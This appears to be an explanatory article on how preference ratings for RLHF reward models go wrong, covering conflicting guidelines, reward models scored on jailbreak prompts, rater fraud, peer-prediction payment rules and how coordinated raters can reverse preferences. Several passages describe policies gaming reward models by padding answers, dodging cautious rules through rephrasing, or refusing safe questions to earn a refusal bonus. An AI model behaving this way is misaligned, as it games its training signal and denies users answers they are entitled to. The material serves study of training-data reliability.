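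Reward models trained mainly on one kind of rating did much worse than chance on the other. This means the two instructions conflict, since a model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored around 50%. But Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture could learn to favour help where it was appropriate and a polite refusal where it wasn't. Larger models did better on both kinds of rating at once and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

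The prompts help explain why mixing worked. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that the two halves of the original ratings contained quite different requests. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent, while most in the harmlessness half were provocations. A reward model could score each response by the instruction that matched its kind of prompt, so the context wasn't really hidden.

The researchers therefore hid the instruction by having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. Given the same instruction as the human raters, GPT-3.5 agreed with them 63% of the time, which the paper says is similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters. Hiding the instruction makes the experiment a cleaner test of the mechanism but weaker evidence about the original dataset, where the prompt often revealed the instruction.

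The researchers trained three reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a Meta language model, using the helpfulness labels for one, the harmlessness labels for another and both for the third. To measure how vulnerable each was to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer), they collected 187 jailbreaks, each with one safe response and one harmful response from ChatGPT or Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two answers to an ordinary request was more helpful.

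| Reward model | Labels used in training | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by low percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
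| Categorical, scored by low percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both preferred the harmful response to 47 of the 187 prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that combining two competing objectives in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks. This is plausible because a harmful response often does what the user asked and so gets a high helpfulness score. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of hiding the instruction from the effect of including helpfulness ratings, which reward compliance. The researchers also didn't train a policy on any of the scores, so the table shows which responses training would have encouraged, not how a finished chatbot would behave.

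### Giving each answer a range of scores

The last four rows of the table use distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. The spread should be narrow for an answer that rates well under every instruction, and wide for one that rates well under some instructions and badly under others.

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model estimates an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

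Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does, but using the normal distribution. The same gap between averages yields a less confident prediction when the spreads are wide. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent raters who split into two camps.

Ranking answers by their average score raised the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to more than 30%. The rate fell only when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their spread of scores, which reflects how bad an answer looks under the least favourable interpretation. It then dropped to 20.3% for one version and 13.4% for the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below that of the standard model.

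One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher average than the refusal but also a much wider spread, so the refusal scored higher at the low percentile. In an example with invented numbers, an article with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 has a 1st percentile of about −1.3, while a refusal with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2.

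A developer can also use the spreads to detect hidden context in its ratings. The paper computes r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement about the same answer. For the mean-and-variance models, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical models, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. Because the two kinds of model give such different values for the same data, a single value means little. A developer would do better to compare r² for each month's ratings with r² for the pooled set, and to investigate when pooling lowers it.

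Ranking by the low percentile suits some guideline changes poorly, though. In the painkiller example, it would penalise the full answer because 40% of the ratings place it last. That is sensible if version 2 is still in force, but if the developer withdrew version 2 as a mistake, the old ratings would still lower the ranking of every full answer.

### When the guideline leaves a trace in the text

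Mixing guidelines can also create a pattern that the policy exploits. The reward model's input doesn't include which version of the guideline a rater used, but the text may indicate it. Suppose raters judge all non-medical prompts in April under a permissive guideline and all medical prompts in May under a cautious one. The reward model can then learn to reward caution in medical conversations.

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, and only the difference between their scores affects training, so the topic can't change that difference by itself. But it can change which other features count. A hedge might raise an answer's score in a medical conversation and lower it elsewhere. The developer may have wanted this, as Anthropic did with its mixture. But if the reward model recognises medical topics by superficial cues, such as the words "dose" and "symptoms", a policy can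 learn to avoid the cautious rule by describing a headache remedy in everyday language. A user could do something similar by rephrasing the question.

Length and style are easier for the policy to exploit, because it controls them. If the April guideline told raters to reward thoroughness, and the thorough answers that month were also long and full of bullet points, the reward model may learn to reward length and bullet points. The policy can then score higher by writing longer answers with more bullet points that are no more thorough. If the May guideline favours brevity only for medical prompts, the policy would still pad its answers to all other prompts.

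None of the experiments in this section tested a guideline version that coincided with length or topic, so these examples are predictions from the mechanism. Some evidence suggests that reward models could miss a change in meaning when the wording is similar. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave reward models pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models. Given one prompt and both answers, the reward models scored the right answer higher about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas people chose it 83% of the time. These reward models were built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and newer ones may do better. In the same study, policies trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful responses.

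### Measuring which features earn points

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find out what a reward model has learned to reward. They compared two open-source reward models from OpenAssistant, a volunteer-led chatbot project. Both were trained on the same three datasets for general language tasks, and one was also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so differences between the models should mostly reflect the extra ratings.

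The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo label the features of both answers in each of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data. The ratings were supposed to teach two of these features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others, which the researchers call "spoiler" features, include eloquence, positive tone and whether the answer is a refusal. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the other labelled features stayed the same, adjusting for differences between prompts.

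The extra training raised the value of a harmless answer from −0.85 points to +2.09, and the value of a refusal from −0.12 to +0.61, on top of any points for being harmless. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.61 points gives a refusal a 65% chance of being preferred over an answer with otherwise identical labels. A policy could exploit this by refusing questions that it could safely answer. The value of a positive tone rose from 0.59 points to 0.77, but the value of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training on more ratings can also weaken a surface preference.

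A regression shows which features go with high scores but not whether those features cause the scores. Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. Agreement between the reward model and the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they checked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13% when rewording made the preferred answer less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected answer more positive.

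The reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, even before any rewording. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier reward model had agreed with the human and the later one did not. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either answer in 73% of cases. Some of the disagreement may also come from conflict between the two instructions.

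The method depends heavily on the labels. When the researchers repeated the labelling with two other language models, the models largely agreed about harmlessness, but their labels for tone and eloquence were sometimes entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The findings about tone are therefore less reliable than those about harmlessness. The list of features also omitted length, which a program can measure without anyone's judgement. To look for traces of a guideline change, a developer could add length, train one reward model on the ratings from each version of the guidelines, and compare the points each feature earns. If bullet points earn 0.1 under one version and 0.9 under the other, and neither version mentions them, the difference is a problem the developer should fix.

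### Keeping, separating or discarding old ratings

The easiest remedy is to record the guideline version with every rating. The developer can then give the reward model the version along with the prompt and the answer, and get scores under the current version. The developer can also work out which old comparisons are still valid. In the painkiller example, partial answers rank above refusals under both versions, so those comparisons can stay, and the developer only needs new ratings for pairs that include a full answer.

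A guideline version number still doesn't record unwritten advice or differences in how raters interpret the guidelines. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point in favour of their own method, which works without a record of what the raters were told. Their method is a useful fallback for data that a developer has already collected, but it can only show that the ratings conflict, so someone still has to find out why and decide which raters to follow.

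Another option is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. The best recent evidence for this comes from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), in which Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data. They made helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed versions of six base models, and trained each version three times. The mixed models often did worse than the models trained only for the criterion being tested. On a test of refusing dangerous requests, for example, the harmless-only models chose correctly 96% of the time and the mixed models 42%. Even when the mixed models chose correctly, they tended to score the better and worse responses closer together, which gives the policy a weaker signal.

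The researchers also identified the neurons (individual computing units) that were most active on each kind of data. The helpful-only and harmless-only models shared about half of these neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The researchers then copied the activity of these neurons from the helpful-only and harmless-only models into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, the two sources tended to shift the mixed model's choices in opposite directions, while on helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero. The conflict between instructions therefore seems to affect the model's internal workings, at least for harmlessness.

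The specialized models also have serious weaknesses. On requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, the harmless-only models chose correctly 6% of the time, compared with 64% for the mixed models and 91% for the helpful-only ones. A developer using separate reward models therefore needs a rule for combining their scores, and has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. This makes the decision explicit, but the developer also has to split the ratings between several models, then train and run all of them. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that mixing causes fewer problems for larger models, so Tanwar and Atanasova's findings may overstate the benefit of separate models for a leading developer. But larger models can distinguish the two instructions only if something in the prompt or the answers shows which one applies.

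The developer can also discard the old ratings. Waiting for new ratings to outnumber them can take a long time. Suppose the developer in the painkiller example has 100,000 ratings under version 1 and then switches to version 2. If it pools all the ratings, the partial answer ranks first only after more than 50,000 new ratings. The refusal ranks above the full answer, as version 2 requires, only after more than 200,000.

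Discarding data also has a downside, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) helps to estimate. In iterated RLHF, the developer repeats the whole process in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. The repetition is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls.

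Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. They trained each new reward model on the latest round's comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, though the compute needed to train the reward model grew in proportion to the number of rounds and the gains shrank after the third. The other two options still improved greatly on a single round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combining them became more competitive when the reward models were larger.

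The simulated rater applied the same standard in every round, so the old comparisons never went out of date. The study therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding valid data, but it doesn't measure the benefit of discarding data collected under a withdrawn guideline. Whether that benefit outweighs the loss will depend on how much the guideline changed and how many new ratings the developer can afford.

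Deleting the ratings also doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from them. In the simulation, restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, and policies that continued from an overoptimised version had difficulty recovering. The same may be true of a policy that learned from an obsolete guideline, though Wolf and colleagues didn't test this.

To check whether old ratings are worth keeping, a developer can set aside some comparisons made under the current guideline, train one reward model with the old ratings and one without, and see which better predicts the raters' choices in those comparisons.

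## How raters come to give coordinated answers

New comparisons are a fair test of old ones only if the raters who made the new ones judged independently. If several raters copied one source, the reward model that best predicts their choices may only have learned to predict that source.

Suppose three raters each have a 75% chance of picking the better of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority picks the better answer 84% of the time, and all three agree on only 44% of tasks. Now suppose all three copy a fourth person who is also right 75% of the time. They agree on every task, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. The developer has paid three raters but gets only one person's judgment, and loses the disagreements that might have helped it find mistakes.

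Raters can give coordinated answers deliberately or without noticing. One person may control many accounts, or raters may share the answers to a test. Members of a team may feel pressure to agree. Raters who have never met may ask the same chatbot or use the same shortcut. Only deliberate coordination is collusion, but the recorded choices can look much the same in every case.

### One operator behind many accounts

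For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on rating platforms. Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, came up most often. The trade exists because platforms pay different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian or Italian account than through a local one. The account's owner takes a share of the earnings. One worker said a Canadian owner gave him 50%.

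A Kenyan man called Mugo told the reporters that he managed a team of these workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Only his word supports the number. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company. AlgorithmWatch thought this unlikely because Remotasks had shut down in Kenya. People in this market have reasons to exaggerate. One seller took $100 from a reporter for an account, asked for another $50 and never handed it over.

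Outlier didn't directly answer when asked whether it could be sure who was doing its tasks. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

If 40 different people use 40 traded accounts, they may still judge independently, although a manager who coaches them could give them all the same misreading of the guideline. If one person uses all 40, the risk depends on how many accounts the project has. Suppose a developer sends each comparison to three accounts chosen at random from the project's 1,000. The operator can decide the majority vote when at least two of the three are theirs, which happens in only about 0.5% of comparisons. On a specialist project with 100 accounts, it happens in 35%.

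The investigation is good evidence that developers may not know who their raters are, but it doesn't show that those raters coordinated their answers. No one in it described entering the same choices through several accounts. One worker attributed account suspensions to poor work, so an operator who wants to keep his accounts has some reason to rate carefully.

Reports about Scale AI's own projects have the same limit. In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that helped train Google's AI. Landymore's summary of Inc.'s report for the news site Futurism, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents defined spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former queue manager said that the team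 assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group. Scale's spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

Spam on that scale wouldn't push the ratings in one direction unless much of it came from a common source, such as the same chatbot. The summary doesn't break the spam down by type.

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found spreadsheets in which Scale had labelled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The files show that Scale suspected cheating and sometimes accused the wrong person, but they don't show what the accused had done. "Cheating" could cover anything from borrowing an account to copying an answer.

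### Shared test answers and pressure to agree

Raters can also collude without using each other's accounts. Vendors test raters with gold questions, and reusing the same questions gives raters a reason to share answers. If one person posts the answers in a private chat, everyone in the chat can pass the test.

The shared answers are usually correct, so they do little direct harm to the data. But they let a rater who would have failed the test stay on the project, and the developer then gives full weight to that rater's choices on other tasks. Those choices may still be independent of everyone else's, in which case the group has colluded only on the test.

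Pressure to agree is harder to classify because it can come from people trying to improve quality. Suppose 70% of a team prefers the warm bakery answer, and the vendor scores each rater by how often they match a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers the blunt answer and knows the team's tastes would match a colleague 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the warm one. If enough of these raters switch, a 70–30 split might become 95–5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap that the reward model is trained to learn grows from 0.85 points to 2.94, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

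Discussing disagreements can also make a team's ratings more accurate, for example if one rater noticed the missing rent and the others didn't. A vendor can still let raters discuss and keep a record of their disagreement by storing each rater's choice from before the discussion as well as the final one.

Cox reports that people in Slack channels linked to OpenAI projects often post a piece of work and ask "Is this AI?" According to one contractor, the answer is usually yes. Anyone who reads the replies before deciding is no longer giving an independent opinion. This example concerns cheating, but a similar channel about which answer to prefer would affect comparisons in the same way.

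### Many raters, one chatbot

Raters who ask a chatbot for help can make the same choices without contacting each other. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One said colleagues use it "all the time" and that doing so is the surest way to get removed. Another admitted using it, blamed a lack of joy in the work, and showed Cox what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

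New Scientist published similar accounts in June 2026, which HuffPost Greece summarised. A trainer called Alice in the article said the practice was very widespread and that companies tried to catch people but probably couldn't stop it. Another trainer, called Bob, had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job looking for others who did the same. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

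The third, called Carol, began by asking a language model to check her work against the project's guidelines. She was trying to follow the rules and was afraid of losing her income. This kind of use may contribute most to shared error. If hundreds of conscientious raters ask one chatbot what "appropriately warm" means, its interpretation could replace theirs, and each would believe they had followed the guideline more closely.

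Suppose 100 raters would split evenly over the bakery answers. Thirty of them ask the same chatbot, which picks the warm answer 90% of the time, and follow its suggestion. The warm answer then gets 62 votes, and the developer sees a preference for warmth that its raters don't have. A consistent lean is enough to cause this, even if the chatbot doesn't give everyone the same reply. If the thirty used several chatbots with different leans, the errors might partly cancel.

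It is unclear how many raters use language models to do their work. In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of 44 workers on Mechanical Turk did. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* covered the result at the time. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because the sample was small, the models were much weaker, and the task was summarising text, which gives people more reason to use a chatbot than choosing between two answers does.

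Researchers have since looked for AI use on Prolific, a platform whose accounts also turned up in the market that AlgorithmWatch investigated. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. The paper also concerns written answers. Contractors on Project Lily give scores and write critiques, so a contractor fired for using AI may have chosen the score and used a chatbot only for the critique. Neither Cox's sources nor the trainers quoted by HuffPost Greece described asking a chatbot which answer to prefer.

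### Picking the longer answer

Raters who have never communicated can still give coordinated answers if they all think of the same shortcut. Choosing the longer answer is an obvious candidate. A rater can see which answer is longer without reading either, and the longer one often contains more. Raters under time pressure, like the GlobalLogic worker whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, have an added reason to use this shortcut.

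Raters who always choose the longer answer favour length in every comparison. Always choosing the answer on the left is just as quick but does less damage if the developer randomises the positions. Raters who do this then choose each answer about half the time, which adds noise without favouring any kind of answer.

None of the journalism shows a group of raters agreeing on which answers to prefer. AlgorithmWatch documented account fraud, Landymore and Ticong relayed evidence of spam and suspected cheating, and Cox and HuffPost Greece described the use of AI. The closest example of deliberately distorted preference ratings came from another of Cox's sources, a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. The contractor acted alone, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired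 for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", while doubting that it made much difference among hundreds of raters.

### When matching pays better than judging

There is better evidence that payment rules can encourage people to coordinate. Developers usually have no answer key for preferences, so they may be tempted to pay raters for matching each other.

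Two honest raters who each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time will match on 62.5% of tasks, because both are right on 56.25% and both are wrong on 6.25%. Two raters who always pick the left answer match on every task, so a rule that awards one point per match gives them 60% more points than the honest raters, even though they do no work.

Researchers have tried to fix this with peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's when nobody can verify the truth. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule that compares raters across several tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) simplified the proof and extended the method. Two raters earn a point if they match on a task they share, and lose a point if one rater's choice on a second task matches the other's choice on a third.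 Matches between the second and third tasks show how often the pair would agree without looking at the same thing.

The table applies this rule to pairs of raters, assuming that the better answer and the longer answer each appear on the left 50% of the time.

| What both raters do | Match on the same task | Match on different tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, 75% accurate | 62.5% | 50% | 0.125 |
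| Always pick the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Pick the answer they think is worse | 62.5% | 50% | 0.125 |

The rule removes the reward for always picking left, but it still rewards raters who all pick the longer answer. Length varies from task to task, just as quality does, so the rule rewards agreement about length in the same way as agreement about quality. These raters earn 0.5 on average, while honest raters who are right with probability q earn (2q − 1)²/2. That is 0.125 at 75% accuracy, a quarter of what the length-pickers earn, and 0.32 at 90%. Even perfect raters would only equal the length-pickers.

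Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time, and honest raters are right 75% of the time regardless of length. A lone rater who always picks the longer answer then matches an honest rater on 55% of shared tasks and earns 0.05, less than the 0.125 that two honest raters each earn. The shortcut earns more as more raters adopt it. Once more than one in seven of a rater's possible partners pick by length, that rater earns more on average by doing the same. Raters can reach this point without talking privately, because each only has to notice which choices earn more.

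The table also shows that two raters who both deliberately choose the worse answer earn as much as an honest pair. Shnayder and colleagues thought this reversal unlikely to matter in practice, because it takes coordination and pays no more than honesty. That is reasonable if raters care only about money, as the theory assumes, but Cox's saboteur didn't. The rule does at least penalise a lone saboteur among honest raters, who would lose 0.125 points per shared task on average.

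The guarantee for honest reporting depends on several other assumptions. Before seeing the tasks, raters must have no reason to expect different answers to different tasks. They must value pay in direct proportion to its amount. They must also not know which tasks they share with whom. If two raters compare task numbers, they can give the same answer on every shared task, while one picks left and the other picks right on all the rest. This earns them a full point per shared task, eight times the honest pay.

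On Project Lily's scale of one to seven, a rater who would give an answer a six can expect that a colleague might give it a five. If raters are paid only for exact matches, both can earn more by reporting every five as a six. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses had given each other's work. The condition under which exact matching rewards honesty held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

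The Correlated Agreement mechanism, an alternative proposed by Shnayder and colleagues, gives a point for any pair of scores that occur together more often than chance would predict, so two raters who give a five and a six can both earn credit. No strategy based on the raters' own judgements then earns more than honesty, and answering without looking earns strictly less. The developer has to know which scores tend to go together, or estimate this from a large number of tasks. The mechanism doesn't stop raters from scoring by length, because its model doesn't include length. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledged, crediting other researchers, that raters may generally do better by coordinating on a signal that the designer never intended.

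### What people did when they could see the payments

Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction on people in 2014. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes their experiment as the first of its kind. Participants from Mechanical Turk played a very simple version of the game. The researchers didn't explain the mathematics, but they described how the payments worked and showed the possible earnings. Participants quickly began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better than the truth. They reported more truthfully when there was no peer-prediction payment.

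The experiment is direct evidence that people will coordinate for money, but the game differed from a rating job in two important ways. Telling the truth took no effort in the game, while judging two long answers takes work, so a payment rule that made participants less honest might still persuade tired raters to read more carefully. Participants could also see how much each combination of reports would earn, while a contractor may never learn how a vendor scores raters.

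Shnayder and colleagues call the 2014 result compelling, but they also cite a study from the same year by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative coordination didn't seem to be a problem. That study allowed many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one without discussing it. A comparison has only two, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to preference ratings. However, that experiment used an older kind of rule that pays more for some uninformative strategies than for the truth, and the multi-task rule was designed to remove that reward.

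### Payments designed for comparisons

Comparisons also violate the assumption that tasks are alike. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and B to answer C, the rater will probably prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment scheme that uses this connection.

In the bakery example, one rater compares the warm answer with the blunt one. A second rater compares a third answer with the blunt one, and another rater compares that third answer with the warm one. Each reports which answer in their pair is better. If the first rater prefers the warm answer, they have some evidence that it is good and that the blunt one is weak, so they should expect the third answer to do better against the blunt answer than against the warm one.

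The rater on the original pair earns 2 points for matching only the person who compared the third answer with the blunt one, and loses 2 for matching only the person who compared it with the warm one. A rater who matches both or neither earns nothing. Raters who always say "first" match both, so they earn zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their payment method, honesty is each rater's best choice if the others are honest, and that no other stable arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. They assume that raters want to maximise their average pay, share the same background beliefs about the answers, and make comparisons that become more decisive as the gap in quality widens. They tested the method on existing data about sushi preferences and users of the music service Last.fm. The data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly, but the incentive still favoured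 honest reporting. The people in those datasets weren't rating chatbot answers for this payment, so the tests don't show how paid raters would react to it. The method may also require up to six times as many comparisons as the developer planned.

Raters still earn more if they all choose the longer answer than if they answer honestly. Suppose the three answers are equally likely to have any combination of quality order and length order, and honest raters judge each pair correctly 75% of the time. Honest raters then earn about 0.17 points on average, while raters who all choose the longer answer earn about 0.67. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only strategies based on a rater's own judgement of quality, not on length.

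*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models instead of paid raters, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. Raters who prefer blunt answers but know that their colleagues prefer warm ones don't share the beliefs that the theory assumes. They may expect to earn more by reporting their colleagues' preference, which is the same pressure towards consensus that a crude agreement score creates.

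Raters may also care more about avoiding a bad score than about their average pay, since a vendor may dismiss anyone who falls below a threshold. Under the multi-task rule, the honest pair in the table gain a point on 31% of shared tasks, get nothing on 50% and lose a point on 19%. The pair who always pick left get zero on every task. The honest pair earn more on average, but a rater who would lose the job over a single negative score is safer always picking left.

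Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, set a stricter standard, under which honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Raters who prefer higher scores then have a reason to be honest even when pay doesn't rise in proportion to the score. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing method naturally met this standard without strong assumptions. They designed one, enforced agreement, that is guaranteed to meet it when each judgement has two possible values, as in a forced choice between two answers but not a rating from one to seven.

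### Paying raters to match a trusted answer

A developer can avoid much of this coordination by comparing raters' answers with those of an evaluator it trusts. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a simple version. With some probability, a rater's reward depends on agreeing with the trusted evaluator; otherwise, the rater gets the reward unconditionally. The evaluator may make mistakes but must not be biased, and only has to judge a limited number of tasks. Compared with a large set of peer-prediction methods that also had some access to trusted evaluations, the simple method gave stronger guarantees and needed fewer trusted evaluations.

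Suppose a trusted evaluator always identifies the better answer, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time. An honest rater matches the evaluator on 75% of checked tasks, while a rater who always picks the longer answer matches on 60%. If the developer checks one task in ten, judging honestly raises the chance of keeping the reward by 1.5 percentage points per task. If careful judging takes ten cents' worth of extra effort per task, the reward must be at least $6.67 per task to make that effort worthwhile. If the developer checks half of the tasks, $1.33 is enough. This incentive doesn't depend on how many other raters use the shortcut, so there is no tipping point at which enough raters using it would lead the rest to switch.

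If the trusted evaluator also favours longer answers, the other raters will learn to do the same because of how they are paid. An evaluator who still follows last month's guideline will penalise raters who have switched to the new one.

Gold questions are a cheaper way to check, since the developer can prepare the answers once and use them with many raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that inspects n of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if the estimated quality passes a statistical test. In an ordinary test, the chance of error falls exponentially as n grows. Liu and colleagues found that when raters adjust their effort strategically, the corresponding rate falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by slightly more than half.

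Their theory implies that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like normal tasks. Raters who share the answers defeat the second requirement, because they can recognise the gold questions and save their effort for them. The first requirement is hard to meet for the judgements that developers most need people to make. A developer can be certain that an answer that invents a bank's address is worse than one that doesn't, but not about whether a bakery owner should hear the praise or the missing rent first. A rater could pass every gold question like the one about the bank and still choose the longer answer whenever the better one isn't obvious.

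## What a coordinated minority of raters can do to a model

One rater who picks the longer answer whenever the better one isn't obvious will barely affect a reward model. If a tenth of the raters do this, they can reverse the model's ranking of some answers, which a tenth of raters choosing at random could not do. This follows from simple arithmetic, and since 2023 researchers have tested how well it holds for trained models by deliberately corrupting preference data.

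### Random mistakes weaken a preference, but coordinated ones can reverse it

Suppose a share p of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B. If raters enter a random share e of their choices the wrong way round, the share of recorded choices that favour A becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

When p is above one half, the last term is negative, so mistakes lower A's share. A still stays ahead as long as e is below one half, and the developer can recover the order by buying more ratings. When e reaches one half, A's share is also one half and the ratings carry no information.

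Suppose a coordinated group makes up a share c of the raters and always chooses B. The other raters judge carefully, and a share p of them prefers A. A's share of the votes is then (1 − c)p, and B overtakes A once c is greater than 1 − 0.5/p. If 80% of careful raters prefer A, the group must make up more than 37.5% of all raters to reverse the result. If only 55% prefer A, about 9% is enough.

| Share of ratings affected | A's share when p is 80%: random flips | A's share when p is 80%: coordinated | A's share when p is 55%: random flips | A's share when p is 55%: coordinated |
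|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 72% | 54% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 64% | 53% | 44% |
| 40% | 56% | 48% | 51% | 33% |

On the clear-cut pair, both kinds of error do similar damage until the group is very large. On the close pair, a group of 10% of raters is enough to reverse the result, and buying more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Close pairs are probably common, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their raters.

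Optimisation then widens the difference. This example applies Shapira and colleagues' idealised rule to the close pair, with β at 10 and a starting model that gives each answer half of the time. A policy trained on accurate ratings gives answer A 88% of the time. Random mistakes in 20% of the ratings reduce that to 77%, but if 20% of the ratings are coordinated, it falls to 8%.

A real group would oppose the other raters on only some pairs. Raters who always pick the longer answer disagree with careful raters only when the shorter answer is better. When the longer answer is better, they exaggerate an existing preference for it. The damage is therefore mainly to good short answers.

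### Small groups in small topics

A small group of raters can have more influence when its ratings are concentrated in one topic. If a group supplies 3% of a project's ratings, spread evenly, it can reverse a majority preference only when less than about 51.5% of the other ratings support it. If all of the group's ratings fall within a topic that makes up a tenth of the data, it supplies 30% of the ratings on that topic and can reverse preferences supported by up to about 71% of the other ratings there. A vendor can create this concentration by accident if it sends all medical prompts to one small team.

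Raters who influence one another only partly are harder to count. Statisticians convert them into an effective number of independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The formula gives the number of independent raters whose average would vary as much as the correlated group's average. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. The limit for a group of any size is 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 at that correlation.

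The effective number measures how much the average varies by chance, but not whether it is biased, as it would be if a misleading guideline affected every rater.

### Corrupting the ratings on purpose

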